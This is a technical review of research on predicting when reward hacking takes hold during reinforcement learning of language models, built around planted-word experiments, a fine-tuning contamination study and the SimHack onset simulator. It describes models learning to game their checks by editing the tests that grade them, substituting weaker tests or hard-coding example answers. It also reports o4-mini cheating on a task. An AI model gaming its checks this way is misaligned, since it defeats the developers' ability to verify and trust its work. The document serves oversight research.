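The simplest forecast uses only the starting model. Before the run, a developer samples from it, measures how often the behavior appears (its base rate), and expects common behaviors to take over sooner than rare ones. Any warning arrives before step 1, which gives the developer enough lead time. It is harder to know how well the base rate predicts the onset step, and what to conclude from a base rate of zero.

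### Six planted words

The most direct test is in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The post is not peer-reviewed, and it is not independent, because Prime Intellect offers hosted model training and used the post to launch a program of free credits for similar experiments. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, wrote stories about an ancient forest, and every story that contained one particular word received a reward that the prompt never mentioned. Each of six words had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step.

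| Word | Base rate | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The rarer the word, the later it became dominant, without exception. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only delays a hack and does not make it safe to ignore.

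The lowest rates are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. All six rates are multiples of 1/640, and 640 stories is five batches' worth, so the company probably counted words in 640 stories. In that case, "ocean" appeared three times, "copper" twice and "Tuesday" once. One appearance in 640 stories gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.87 percent, which includes the measured rates of the other two words. The order of the bottom three could therefore be partly due to chance. These runs also can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because all six words earned a reward and spread.

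### A growth law, and where it breaks

Prime Intellect did not fit a growth law. The calculations in this subsection are not the company's and use only its published numbers.

Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by the same factor, then rescales all probabilities so that they sum to one. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, so the odds grow by a constant factor $e^k$ per step. From a base rate $p_0$, they reach 1, which is a rate of 50 percent, after

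$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

steps. "Forgotten" started at 7.81 percent and took 11 steps, which gives $k = 0.224$, or a rise in the odds of about 25 percent per step. With this $k$, the law predicts 18.5 steps for "midnight", which took 18. It also implies that doubling the base rate saves about three steps, close to the three to five that the company reports for words above 1 percent. That is only one successful prediction, however, and the law fails for every rarer word. It predicts about 24 steps for "ocean", which took 44, and about 29 for "Tuesday", which took more than 100.

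Errors in the base rates cannot explain the gap. Even if the base rate for "Tuesday" were 0.004 percent, the bottom of its range, the word should have needed only 45 steps.

A better explanation is that a behavior has to appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. At a rate of 0.16 percent, only about one in five batches of 128 samples contains the word "Tuesday", and the other batches don't reinforce it. The first occurrence takes only five or six steps on average, so waiting for it explains little of the delay. But most of the batches after that also lack the word. If the odds grow by 25 percent only on steps whose batch contains it, "Tuesday" needs about 47 steps, which is still less than half the number it took.

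The remaining delay may come from the strength of the push. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what GRPO does when every rollout either succeeds or fails. In a large group with success rate $p$, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, but successes make up only a share $p$ of the rollouts, so their combined weight is

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

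A behavior that is 100 times rarer gets about a tenth of the push. If the logarithm of the odds climbs at a rate proportional to this weight, integrating from $p_0$ to one half gives

$$t_{50} = C\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}} - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}\right),$$

and the 11 steps for "forgotten" give $C = 3.5$.

| Word | Observed steps | Constant growth | Growth only in batches with the word | Push that weakens with rarity |
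|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) |
| Midnight | 18 | 18.5 | 19 | 27 |
| Ocean | 44 | 24 | 28 | 51 |
| Copper | 45 | 26 | 33 | 62 |
| Tuesday | more than 100 | 29 | 47 | 88 |

The last column is too high for "midnight" and "copper", but it is the only one anywhere near the three rarest words. Small groups should slow learning of the rarest words further. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's expected update from $K$ rollouts is at most $K\sqrt{K-1}\,p$ times the gradient of $\ln p$. When a group seldom contains more than one success, the update therefore shrinks in proportion to $p$ rather than $\sqrt{p}$. "Tuesday" may also have been slow for a reason unrelated to rarity. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, but rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage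 points, with "iron" up by 20, because the model had to write a different kind of story to include a weekday.

The choice of law matters most for rare behaviors, which are the ones that most worry developers. For a base rate of one in a million, the constant-growth law predicts onset at step 62, and the weakening-push law predicts it at about step 3,500. Both predictions are too early, because the first instance would take about 7,800 steps to appear in batches of 128. Even if rare hacks would eventually take hold, they could take longer to do so than any planned run.

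### The same word on easier and harder tasks

In a further set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the hidden word fixed and changed the task around it. The model wrote short texts under rules such as "use no commas" and "write exactly five sentences". Its reward combined a visible score for following the rules with a hidden score for the word "silver":

$$r = (1-w)\, r_{\text{visible}} + w\, r_{\text{hidden}}.$$

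The prompts stayed identical, so the base rate of "silver" did too. Only the scoring of the rules changed.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must hold | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
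| Average over seven rules | rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Among runs with the same word and the same base rate, the slowest took twice as long to reach onset as the fastest. The hack spread fastest when the model could not improve its score on the visible task, either because it already had full marks or because it could not score at all.

GRPO would produce such an effect because it divides each rollout's difference from the mean reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 contains the word and the hidden weight $w$ is 0.2. If all 16 have the same visible score, the rollout with the word has an advantage of 3.9. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and this rollout's visible score is average, the larger denominator reduces its advantage to about 1.1, and most of the update goes toward following the rules.

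Hacking increased when the company added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", even though this rules out "silver". Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule mainly made the visible task harder to improve at. Hacking also took off earliest with a system prompt that banned writing about metals. "Silver" took off at step 41 with this prompt, compared with step 51 with a prompt that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern and step 64 with no system prompt. On a model with three billion parameters, the ban again led to the earliest takeoff, at step 53 compared with 66 without a prompt, but the permissive prompt produced no takeoff within 100 steps. The company suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely. If so, the ban raised the base rate, which a developer could have seen by sampling before the run. The post gives no base rates for these prompts.

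A base rate can rank behaviors within one training setup, but predicting the onset step also requires an estimate of how fast that setup amplifies them. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial hacking rate alone did not determine onset.

Prime Intellect also tracked the variance of the hidden reward within each group of rollouts. In every run that hacked, this variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when between 34 and 58 percent of texts contained the word. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of texts containing the word. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, and the company defined takeoff as the point where $p$ passes 0.5 and stays there, so the peak was almost bound to coincide with takeoff. At low rates, the variance is almost equal to $p$, so its early rise provides the same information as counting the texts that contain the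 word.

Counting the texts that contained the word would have given some warning. The word went from near zero to about half of the texts in roughly 20 steps. At the growth rate fitted above, an alarm set at 1 percent would also come about 20 steps before an onset defined as 50 percent.

### A hack planted by earlier fine-tuning

A behavior's base rate depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning, and a few bad examples can change it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game set up as a small programming task. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the solution and the test that checked it. Training rewarded passing the test. A separate check, never used in training, showed whether the arithmetic was right, so a rollout counted as a hack if it passed the test with a wrong solution.

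Researchers trained eight openly available models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2 percent, fewer than 200, passed because o4-mini had cheated.

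After this fine-tuning, all the models still had hacking rates close to zero. Several then learned the hack within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96 percent when it always chose its most likely next token, and 85 percent with ordinary random sampling. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the same training, the model's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout.

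In one experiment, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were replaced with hacks to measure how the share of bad examples affects onset. In all three small models, hacking began later with the 5 percent share than with the larger shares. The share also affected the final level of hacking in two of the models. Both reached between 45 and 52 percent with the larger shares, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent with the smallest. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 percent with every share.

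The share of hacks in the fine-tuning set seems to matter more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20 percent with the original set, which had nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80 percent with 100 hacks among 2,000. The two sets also differed in size, so this comparison is less clean than the one at fixed size.

A developer could use the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data as an early signal. It is available before reinforcement learning starts, and in this experiment it was more informative than a starting rate near zero. But it gave a false alarm for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hacking rate stayed near zero throughout despite the same contaminated fine-tuning. The starting rates apparently did not distinguish this model from those that later hacked most of the time, although a much larger sample might have shown a difference.

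### Behaviors the starting model never shows

Both growth laws give an infinite waiting time when $p_0$ is zero. Mroueh derives the same result from an idealized GRPO, in which each round of training produces the best possible policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds of success after each round are the starting odds multiplied by some factor, so odds of zero stay at zero. If reinforcement learning works like this, a developer who samples the starting model enough can find everything that training could amplify.

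Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods do work roughly like this. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt contributes

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

so a success rate of 1 percent contributes 0.01 at $k = 1$ and 0.72 at $k = 128$. Large values of $k$ therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt almost never shows.

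Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their starting models at small $k$ but fewer at large $k$. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. To check that the successes at large $k$ were not lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 school-level problems that the starting model solved in under 5 percent of attempts. For 24 of them, they found at least one sound solution. The trained models' solutions were also reasonably probable under the starting models. This evidence suggests that the trained models produced existing solutions more often but lost some others.

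*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view. Reinforcement learning changed the model's output distribution but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

The main reply is that overall pass@k can miss gains on some problems when losses on others offset them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks only the problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, while other problems stopped being solvable, more of them as training continued. Another reply, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was statistically indistinguishable from zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly positive by the end.

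Neither reply shows that the starting probability was zero. A model that fails 256 times in a row can still have a success rate of 1.2 percent, which is higher than the base rates of "ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday". Similarly, a feature indistinguishable from zero may be weak rather than absent. The dispute is partly about how much sampling is enough.

Sampling settings also affect the measured base rate. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and dropped the least likely tokens, which both suppress rare outputs. Training runs often sample at a temperature of 1, so a developer should measure base rates with the planned run's settings.

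Some rare behaviors also disappear instead of growing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a simplified model with two ways of answering, where training can settle on the wrong one before the rare correct one appears in a batch. A hack could disappear the same way if honest solutions earn reward first. A nonzero base rate would then be a false alarm, even though the reward favors the hack.

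### Jumps from zero reward

When no rollout succeeds, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that training stalled for this reason on a graph-search task. Runs using methods that encourage varied answers, divide credit among steps, or reshape the reward still ended with no successes on the test set. Adding easier problems to the training data allowed the model to start learning.

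In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got a model past this barrier and observed a sudden jump. Their task was a puzzle game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by colored tape. They invented a programming language for it, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. On the HAS family of puzzles, the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Across those 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below 0.023 percent.

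Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then trained for about 100 steps with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. That share rose but soon levelled off, and almost no programs passed every test. After they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. They saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model, on another puzzle family, and on programs that simulate bouncing balls, where success jumped to about 70 percent near step 200.

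The jump could be a sudden discovery, or steady growth that only looks sudden on a linear scale. The push derived above is weaker when successes are rarer, which could produce such a curve without any single breakthrough. If the success rate is 0.01 percent after the partial-credit phase and later reaches 50 percent, it would be below 1 percent for 90 percent of that time. If that part took 450 steps, the climb from 1 to 50 percent would take about 50. The starting rate here is assumed, but the example is a reason to plot the success rate on a logarithmic scale and to sample enough to follow it below 1 percent. With 768 rollouts per step, a rate of 0.01 percent yields about one success every 13 steps, so a single batch gives almost no information about the rate.

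Partial credit rose several hundred steps before the jump. It also rose modestly on PREPEND, a harder puzzle family, but the model never produced a complete solution there, so that rise was a false alarm. Experience with related puzzles was not a simple predictor either. The model mastered HAS after practicing puzzles about matching patterns, but not after practicing similarly difficult puzzles that treated the colors as binary numbers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the skills involved, since HAS also requires finding a pattern in the tape. To forecast a new behavior from its component skills, a developer would have to know which skills those are.

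Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for a precursor in the failed attempts themselves. They trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same 1,024 problems for 10 steps and watched for problems that went from no correct answer to at least one. Their signal was the entropy of the model's next-token choices early in an answer. With $H_t$ as the entropy at token $t$, $e^{H_t}$ is roughly the number of next tokens the model is seriously choosing among, and the score is

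$$d = \frac{\text{average of } e^{H_t} \text{ over the first 20 percent of the answer}}{\text{average of } e^{H_t} \text{ over the whole answer}}.$$

Failed answers tended to have higher scores on problems the model later solved than on problems that stayed unsolved. This signal appeared at most a few steps before the model solved the problem, and Zhu and colleagues state that their summary statistics are not calibrated predictors. They chose the 20 percent window by comparing three windows on the same pair of runs they used to show the effect.

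That pair of runs is weak evidence. Both continued from the same checkpoint and differed only in random sampling. The run with the higher average score (0.92, compared with 0.81) newly solved 120 training problems but no longer solved 116 that it had solved before, a net gain of 4. The other run newly solved about 118 and no longer solved about 103, a net gain of 15.

So many reversals suggest that sampling noise plays a large part. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as unsolved if all 64 attempts failed. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts will fail all 64 about 53 percent of the time. Some problems that appeared to jump from zero may therefore have had a success rate above zero all along, and the entropy score may partly be detecting those problems.

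## Simulating a training run from smaller runs: SimHack

Forecasting onset from a behavior's base rate also requires knowing how quickly training amplifies the behavior. In work done at Google Research, Deng and colleagues tried to learn this speed from low-compute runs of a small model. Their simulator, SimHack, uses it to forecast compute-intensive runs of a larger model before they start. They define onset as the point at which the behavior appears in half of the rollouts.

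Runs of the same training recipe reach onset at different steps, so SimHack forecasts a distribution of onset steps. A recipe consists of the starting model, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the number of rollouts per prompt and the learning rate, which scales each update.

### How the simulator works

SimHack simulates training without running a language model. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack, or anything else ("other"). The starting values come from sampling the starting model many times on every prompt.

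At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts that the recipe schedules, samples from each prompt's outcome probabilities, and scores the outcomes much as GRPO does. A learned rule then shifts the probabilities for every prompt in the pool, including those not in the batch.

Suppose the pool has two prompts, and the first step uses only prompt 1. SimHack draws 16 rollouts and gets four correct answers, one hack and 11 failures. The five rewarded rollouts score above the group's average. Suppose the learned rule then multiplies the ratio of each behavior's probability to that of "other" by the factors below. These factors are invented and larger than a single real step would produce.

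| Prompt and behavior | Before | Factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, correct | 25% | 1.2 | 27.8% |
| Prompt 1, hack | 5% | 1.6 | 7.4% |
| Prompt 1, other | 70% | 1 | 64.8% |
| Prompt 2, correct | 10% | 1.05 | 10.4% |
| Prompt 2, hack | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Prompt 2, other | 89% | 1 | 88.1% |

The rate of hacking on prompt 2 rises by half, even though the step included no rollouts for that prompt. The result depends a good deal on chance, because the 16 rollouts had a 44 percent probability of containing no hack, and the simulation would then have taken a different course. Deng and colleagues ran 100 simulations per recipe and recorded the onset steps.

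Let $\Delta_t$ be the logarithm of the factor accumulated by step $t$ for one behavior on one prompt. Apart from some smoothing between steps, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \rho_t\,(A_t \Delta_t + b_t).$$

SimHack computes $A_t$ and $b_t$ from the outcomes of the current batch, and $\rho_t$ follows the recipe's learning rate. Since $\Delta$ starts at zero, only $b_t$ matters at the first step. Later, $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the changes training has already made.

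This form comes from an earlier simulator for ordinary training on examples. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) predicts a model's loss on a test example by multiplying the previous loss by one learned number and adding another, both of which depend on the current batch. If two training examples each halve the loss, it falls from 100 to 50 and then to 25, so the second example reduces it by less, an effect that purely additive methods miss. SimHack has to draw outcomes at random because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples, so they aren't known in advance as they are in ordinary training.

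The larger prompt pool contains 992 problems with two behaviors each, so a full table of how every behavior affects every other would need almost four million entries, far too many to learn from ten runs. SimHack instead gives each pair of prompt and behavior one short list of numbers for how it influences other pairs and another for how it responds to them. The product of one pair's influence list and another's response list gives the first pair's effect on the second. Deng and colleagues chose the numbers to make the outcomes of the reference runs, the small runs used for fitting, as likely as possible.

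### 325 runs on programming puzzles

The dataset contains 325 runs of two open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The runs cover 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The tasks were medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles.

Deng and colleagues planted one of two loopholes in each run. One let the model replace the official tests with its own, and the other let it pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. They labelled every rollout using hidden tests and checks specific to each loophole. Substituting weaker tests counted as a hack even if the solution was correct.

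In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe, and then used to forecast eight recipes for the 4B model. Each of those eight had ten real runs with different random seeds. All eight used the loophole with substituted tests, so the main results cover only one hack. Hard-coding was tested on a smaller scale, with five runs of each model.

### How close the forecasts came

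Deng and colleagues compared SimHack with predictions from real runs of the target recipe. They randomly split each recipe's ten runs in half, used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other, and averaged the errors over 100 such splits. They scored SimHack against the same held-out halves.

| Target recipe | Error of SimHack's median | Error of the median of five real runs |
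|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first shuffle | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second shuffle | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most often hacked prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most often hacked prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 8.5% | 22.3% |
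| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed median onset, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

A simulation fitted to a smaller model can beat real runs of the target because the median of five runs is noisy. The median of all ten runs always lies between the medians of the two five-run halves, so a forecaster who knew it would have about half the error of the five-run estimate, or roughly 12 percent. SimHack's average error is already at that level, so it is no larger than the scatter in the runs used to score it. That is a strong result for a model fitted elsewhere, but it doesn't show that simulation is generally better than running the recipe, since more seeds would improve the real estimate too.

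Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset of any run that never reaches 50 percent hacking, which almost certainly explains the perfect score in the first row. Two independent estimates would be unlikely to match exactly in every split unless the real runs and the typical simulation had all ended without onset. SimHack deserves credit for forecasting that, but the zero also lowers the average error. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the real runs. The rule also assigns the same onset to a run that was about to reach 50 percent and one that would never have hacked.

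This recipe is also the main test's only evidence about false alarms, and one recipe is far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. SimHack's forecast of the 20th percentile of onset, the step by which one run in five has started hacking, also had zero error here, so at most about a fifth of the simulations can have reached onset.

The 20th percentile matters to a developer who wants to stop before hacking becomes likely. Deng and colleagues scored it with a loss that penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is equally too early. SimHack's average loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs. This small advantage depends on the recipe that put the most often hacked prompts last. Without that recipe, the real runs have the lower loss, 0.055 compared with 0.069. The evidence therefore supports SimHack more strongly as a forecast of typical onset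 than of early onset.

An earlier experiment, *Steering RL Training*, used the same kind of loophole and the same 4B model, with 16 rollouts per prompt and the learning rate that Deng and colleagues use by default. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of attempts before training and found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. An error of 11.3 percent on an onset in that range would be about ten steps.

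### Why the base rate was not enough

The main table has no base-rate baseline. A base rate could not have ranked these eight recipes, because they all start from the same model and so have the same base rate, yet their onsets differed widely. In a separate comparison of starting models, a model with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

Comparing SimHack with a simple forecast that takes the recipe into account would have been more informative. Such a forecast could scale the median onset of the small reference runs by the learning rate, or it could predict onset from the base rate and the number of rollouts, using a growth law like those fitted to Prime Intellect's planted words. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of SimHack's accuracy depends on the learned effects between prompts.

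For the hard-coding loophole, a count of all the early rollouts that passed only the visible examples would have mostly measured the wrong behavior. Many of those rollouts were ordinary wrong solutions that happened to fit the examples. Deliberate hard-coding was much rarer, but it later became dominant.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theoretical explanation using nearly the same three groups: correct rollouts ($G$), hacks ($H$) and rejected rollouts ($N$). Let $q$ be the share of hacks among the rollouts that the checker accepts, and let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a small change of the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of each group. Training on the checker's reward then raises $q$ exactly when

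$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The product on the left, which they call leakage, is positive when changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. The other term is never negative and grows with $q$. When hacks are rare, $q$ is close to zero, so leakage mostly determines whether hacks gain on correct answers. If the squared length is 1 and leakage is −0.02, hacks gain only once they make up more than 2 percent of accepted rollouts. If leakage is +0.02, they gain from any starting share. Hacks can therefore gain on correct answers in one setup and lose ground in another with the same base rate, and sampling the starting model does not show whether leakage is positive or negative.

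In the simplest case, one prompt with a separate adjustable parameter for each outcome, leakage is −1 and the squared length is 2. The condition becomes $2q > 1$, so hacks gain share only if they are already the majority of accepted rollouts. Under these idealized updates, a rare hack can overtake correct answers only if parameters shared with other prompts or outcomes increase its share. SimHack's effects between prompts roughly measure that influence. The theory assumes a checker that never rejects a correct answer and exact, continuous updates without sampling noise, so it explains how a base rate can fail to predict onset but doesn't give the step at which onset occurs.

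### Rollouts, learning rate and prompt order

More rollouts per prompt led to earlier onset. If a prompt produces a hack 1 percent of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance. But a step with 64 rollouts per prompt generates four times as much text as a step with 16, so hacking can start after fewer steps without taking less computation. With a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, hacking does not seem to have become dominant before the runs ended.

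Prompt order also affected when hacking began, even with the same prompts and starting model. Starting with easy problems, which developers often do because it can help a model learn, led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in the run, where few correct answers compete with hacks. This explanation is consistent with how GRPO gives larger advantages to rare successes.

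They used SimHack to look for orders that would delay hacking, including standard orders and several designed by hand for this purpose. They then trained the 4B model on the four hand-made orders that looked best in simulation and on four standard orders. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average with the hand-made orders than with the standard ones. The share of correct solutions without hacking, measured before onset, was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

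Nearly doubling the time before onset without losing accuracy is a large practical gain, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the simulator. People designed all four orders to delay hacking, and no real runs tested the designs that SimHack rejected. If those designs would have done equally well, the gain came from the designers' work and not from SimHack's selection.

Across all eight orders, simulated and real onset had a rank correlation of 0.79. With so few points, an approximate 95 percent interval runs from below 0.2 to about 0.96. The orders also fall into two groups by construction, four standard orders and four selected designs. A forecaster who correctly put every selected design after every standard order, but ranked them at random within each group, would have an expected correlation of 0.76. The correlation is therefore good evidence that SimHack can separate very different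 orders, but weak evidence that it can choose between similar ones.

SimHack can also rank prompts by how much a hack on one raises hacking on the others. The example solutions for the top three prompts were all shortcuts or hard-coded answers. A convincing test would be to remove such prompts, train again and see whether the onset of hacking changed.

### What a developer needs beforehand

SimHack requires a known hack and a way to label it in the reference runs. The labels can't come from rewards alone, because hacks and correct answers earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with the full training record, but no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts, raises an alarm equally often whether or not hacks are present.

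The prompts must also come from the same pool, since a new prompt has no learned numbers for its effects on others. The ten reference runs took only about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single 4B run, but estimating the starting probabilities takes compute too. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million rollouts, or some 20 times as many as a typical 4B run produces. They don't report how much compute this took. Sampling takes less compute per rollout than training, and the results can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model. Someone with only one recipe to test may need less compute to simply run it.

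### From small models to large ones

When SimHack moves from the 0.6B to the 4B model, it changes only the starting probabilities and keeps the same update rule. This assumes that both models learn equally fast from the same outcomes. One target recipe used the same prompt order and settings as the reference runs, so model size was the main difference. SimHack's error on that recipe was 13.8 percent, so the assumption held up over a sevenfold increase in size, though frontier models are far larger than either model.

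Researchers have extrapolated average performance across wider gaps in scale. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted learning curves to models with up to 32 billion parameters and matched the curve of a 72-billion-parameter model after adjusting two of the curve's parameters for that model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a successful forecast for a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation, but warns that small runs alone can never establish whether their results carry over. That requires a check at the larger size, like the one Deng and colleagues did at four billion parameters.

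Hacking may be especially hard to predict from smaller runs because its rate can fall as models get larger. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on questions about images, and under the better of two rewards, the hacking rate fell from 25.5 percent at two billion parameters to 11.9 percent at 32 billion. If larger models settle at lower rates, a larger run may never reach a 50 percent threshold that small runs cross. SimHack would forecast this correctly only if the starting probabilities captured the difference.

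Training small models with very low learning rates probably won't improve transfer between model sizes here. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that doing so made small models better guides to choosing training data for larger ones. But a simulator of hacking needs reference runs in which hacking spreads, and a low learning rate can prevent that from happening before the run ends.

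Transfer between model families is also uncertain. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes fine-tuning models on examples of hacking. The hacking generalized to other coding problems much more readily in models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family than in Qwen3 models. SimHack's estimates of the effects between prompts come entirely from Qwen3, so they might predict onset too late for GPT-OSS.

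EleutherAI has also tried to estimate how likely particular exploits are while they are still rare. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to produce an exploit, insert the copy's reasoning at the start of the original model's answers, and adjust the estimate to account for the inserted text. Early in training, the estimates are too low by orders of magnitude. They might still help to rank exploits, but they are too inaccurate to use as starting probabilities for forecasting onset.

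Deng and colleagues published SimHack in October 2026, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. They plan to release the dataset, which would let others test simpler forecasts on the same runs.

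## Response length and entropy

SimHack can forecast a hack only if someone has already named it and can label it. Response length and entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, can be tracked without naming or labeling a hack. Training software normally logs the average of both at every step, which takes almost no extra computation because it has already generated the answers and computed the probabilities. The local learning coefficient also works without a named behavior, but it takes extra computation. If either average changed before a hack spread, it would provide a warning with less computation than any other available signal.

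### What an average can register

At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible next token $i$ a probability $p_i$. The entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Suppose only three tokens are plausible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04, and the effective number of choices, $e^{1.04}$, is about 2.8. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11 and the effective number is 1.1. The logged figure is the average entropy over every position in every answer of a batch.

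Rare hacks barely change these averages, just as they barely change mean reward. Suppose honest answers average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, and a hacked answer takes 200. If one rollout in a thousand hacks, mean length falls by 0.8 tokens, while the sampling error for a batch of 768 rollouts is 18 tokens. The fall exceeds two sampling errors only when about 4.5 percent of rollouts hack. In the hypothetical run introduced at the start, where the odds of hacking double every 20 steps, this happens at about step 111. Counting hacks directly would show them passing 1 percent of rollouts 44 steps earlier.

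Entropy has the same problem. Suppose the model commits to the hack at a single token, with probability $p$. The entropy at that token is 0.008 when $p$ is 0.1 percent and 0.056 when $p$ is 1 percent. It peaks at 0.69 when $p$ is 50 percent, which is also the onset if onset is defined as 50 percent. In a 1,000-token answer, that token adds at most 0.0007 to the average entropy.

Average response length or entropy could give early warning of a reward hack only if the model's ordinary answers changed before the hack spread. That is possible, but it needs evidence.

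### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

Much of the interest in length comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The answers grew longer throughout training as accuracy rose. Words such as "wait" became several times more frequent, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" at which the model learned to re-examine its steps. Many researchers took the growing length as a sign that new reasoning abilities were developing.

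In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the self-reflection that grew alongside response length was new. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition mathematics questions and looked for self-reflection with both a keyword search and a language model. The model already reflected fairly often before any reinforcement learning, in phrases such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". Nearly all the other base models they tested did so too. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

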